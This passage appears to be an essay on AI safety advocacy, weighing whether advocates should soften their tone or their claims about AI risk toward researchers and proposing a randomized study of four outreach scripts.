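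No survey seems to have asked the same researchers about AI risk before and after July. Playtech reports that most respondents to the small Cybernews survey that October thought the major risks came from how people might use AI. If they are typical, the incident did not make loss of control the field's main worry. But there is no earlier Cybernews survey to compare with, and respondents may have become more worried about both dangers.

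Polls of the American public are more regular, but they aren't much evidence of what researchers think. The Straits Times reports that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. With about 1,300 people in each poll, a rise that small could easily be due to chance. Both polls were also taken after the incident became public, so we can't use them to measure its immediate effect.

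### Changing the tone or changing the claim

People who favour milder outreach believe many researchers would have been allies if advocates had treated them differently. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* recommends explaining rather than convincing, being open to criticism, and sharing existing research papers. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors supported several of the pause letter's proposals, and Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed an earlier bill, worked on a report that led to a safety law. Advocates could have cooperated with such people on testing and disclosure without first settling whether AI might kill everyone.

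Others think researchers objected to the claim itself. The people Gates interviewed mostly had substantive reasons for doubting it, and the introduction that Gates's later respondents liked best made no explicit claim about existential risk. If advocates win someone's support by leaving out the part they believe matters most, that person has not agreed to that part and may feel deceived on learning about it. Jacob Coxon makes a related complaint, that AI executives tone down their fears for the press. If he is right, outsiders who hear only the public version will underestimate how worried those executives are.

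An advocate can be milder by changing their tone or by changing their claim, but only changing the claim is likely to mislead anyone. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He stated an alarming belief calmly and admitted his uncertainty. Someone who believed the same thing but told researchers that they would all certainly die would mislead them by overstating the risk.

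A calmer tone would help Eliezer Yudkowsky less than it would help someone with milder views, because his view sounds extreme when described accurately. Some researchers would reject it however he expressed it. If they are a large share of the people who object, a calmer tone could have prevented only a little of the opposition.

### An experiment that could settle it

Investigators could separate the effects of tone and claim by randomly assigning researchers to different approaches. They would first ask recent conference authors about many aspects of AI's future, including the risk of catastrophe, so that the purpose was not obvious. Each participant would then have a half-hour video call with a machine learning researcher trained to follow one of four scripts:

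| | Explains and invites questions | Presses the listener to change what they work on |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses technical failures only | Group A | Group B |
| Also argues that AI could cause extinction | Group C | Group D |

A fifth group would receive no call. The investigators would assign whole laboratories to each group, rather than individuals, because colleagues talk. They would also use the same callers for every script, so that a caller's charm did not make one script look better.

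A year later, a different organisation would ask all five groups how large they think the risk is, how confident they are in that estimate, and whether they would trust a new finding from an AI safety researcher. It would also record what they did, such as whether they accepted an invitation to review a safety paper or signed a petition for or against regulation. A survey of beliefs alone would miss anyone who became more worried but still refused to work with the people who had pressed them.

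If pressure causes backlash, groups B and D should trust advocates less than A and C, and less than the group that received no call. If researchers object to the claim itself, C and D should respond less favorably than A and B, whatever the tone. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, the clear explanation in C should increase concern most among people who knew least beforehand. If career interest and older quarrels explain the backlash, results should differ little between the scripts.

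The study would be large but feasible. To detect a difference of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale like Field's, it would need about 360 people on each side of a comparison. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers would reduce this to about 185 if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7. Each side of a main comparison combines two of the four groups, so 100 people per group would be enough, plus another 200 who received no call. Allowing for 30% to drop out and for similar answers from people in the same laboratory, the study would need to start with about 1,000 people. At the 10% response rate of AI Impacts' latest survey, that means about 10,000 invitations, roughly half as many as AI Impacts sent. Finding out whether pressure does more harm when combined with talk of extinction would take about four times as many people.

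The investigators would deliberately annoy some participants and might turn them against AI safety. They could limit the harm by using only approaches that advocates already use and by stopping early if trust fell sharply. Participants would also be unusually patient, which would probably make backlash look milder than it is. And a private call can't reproduce the effect of an op-ed that everyone in a department reads and argues about. But if another incident like the one in July happened during the study, it would reach all five groups, so the investigators could still attribute differences between them to the calls.
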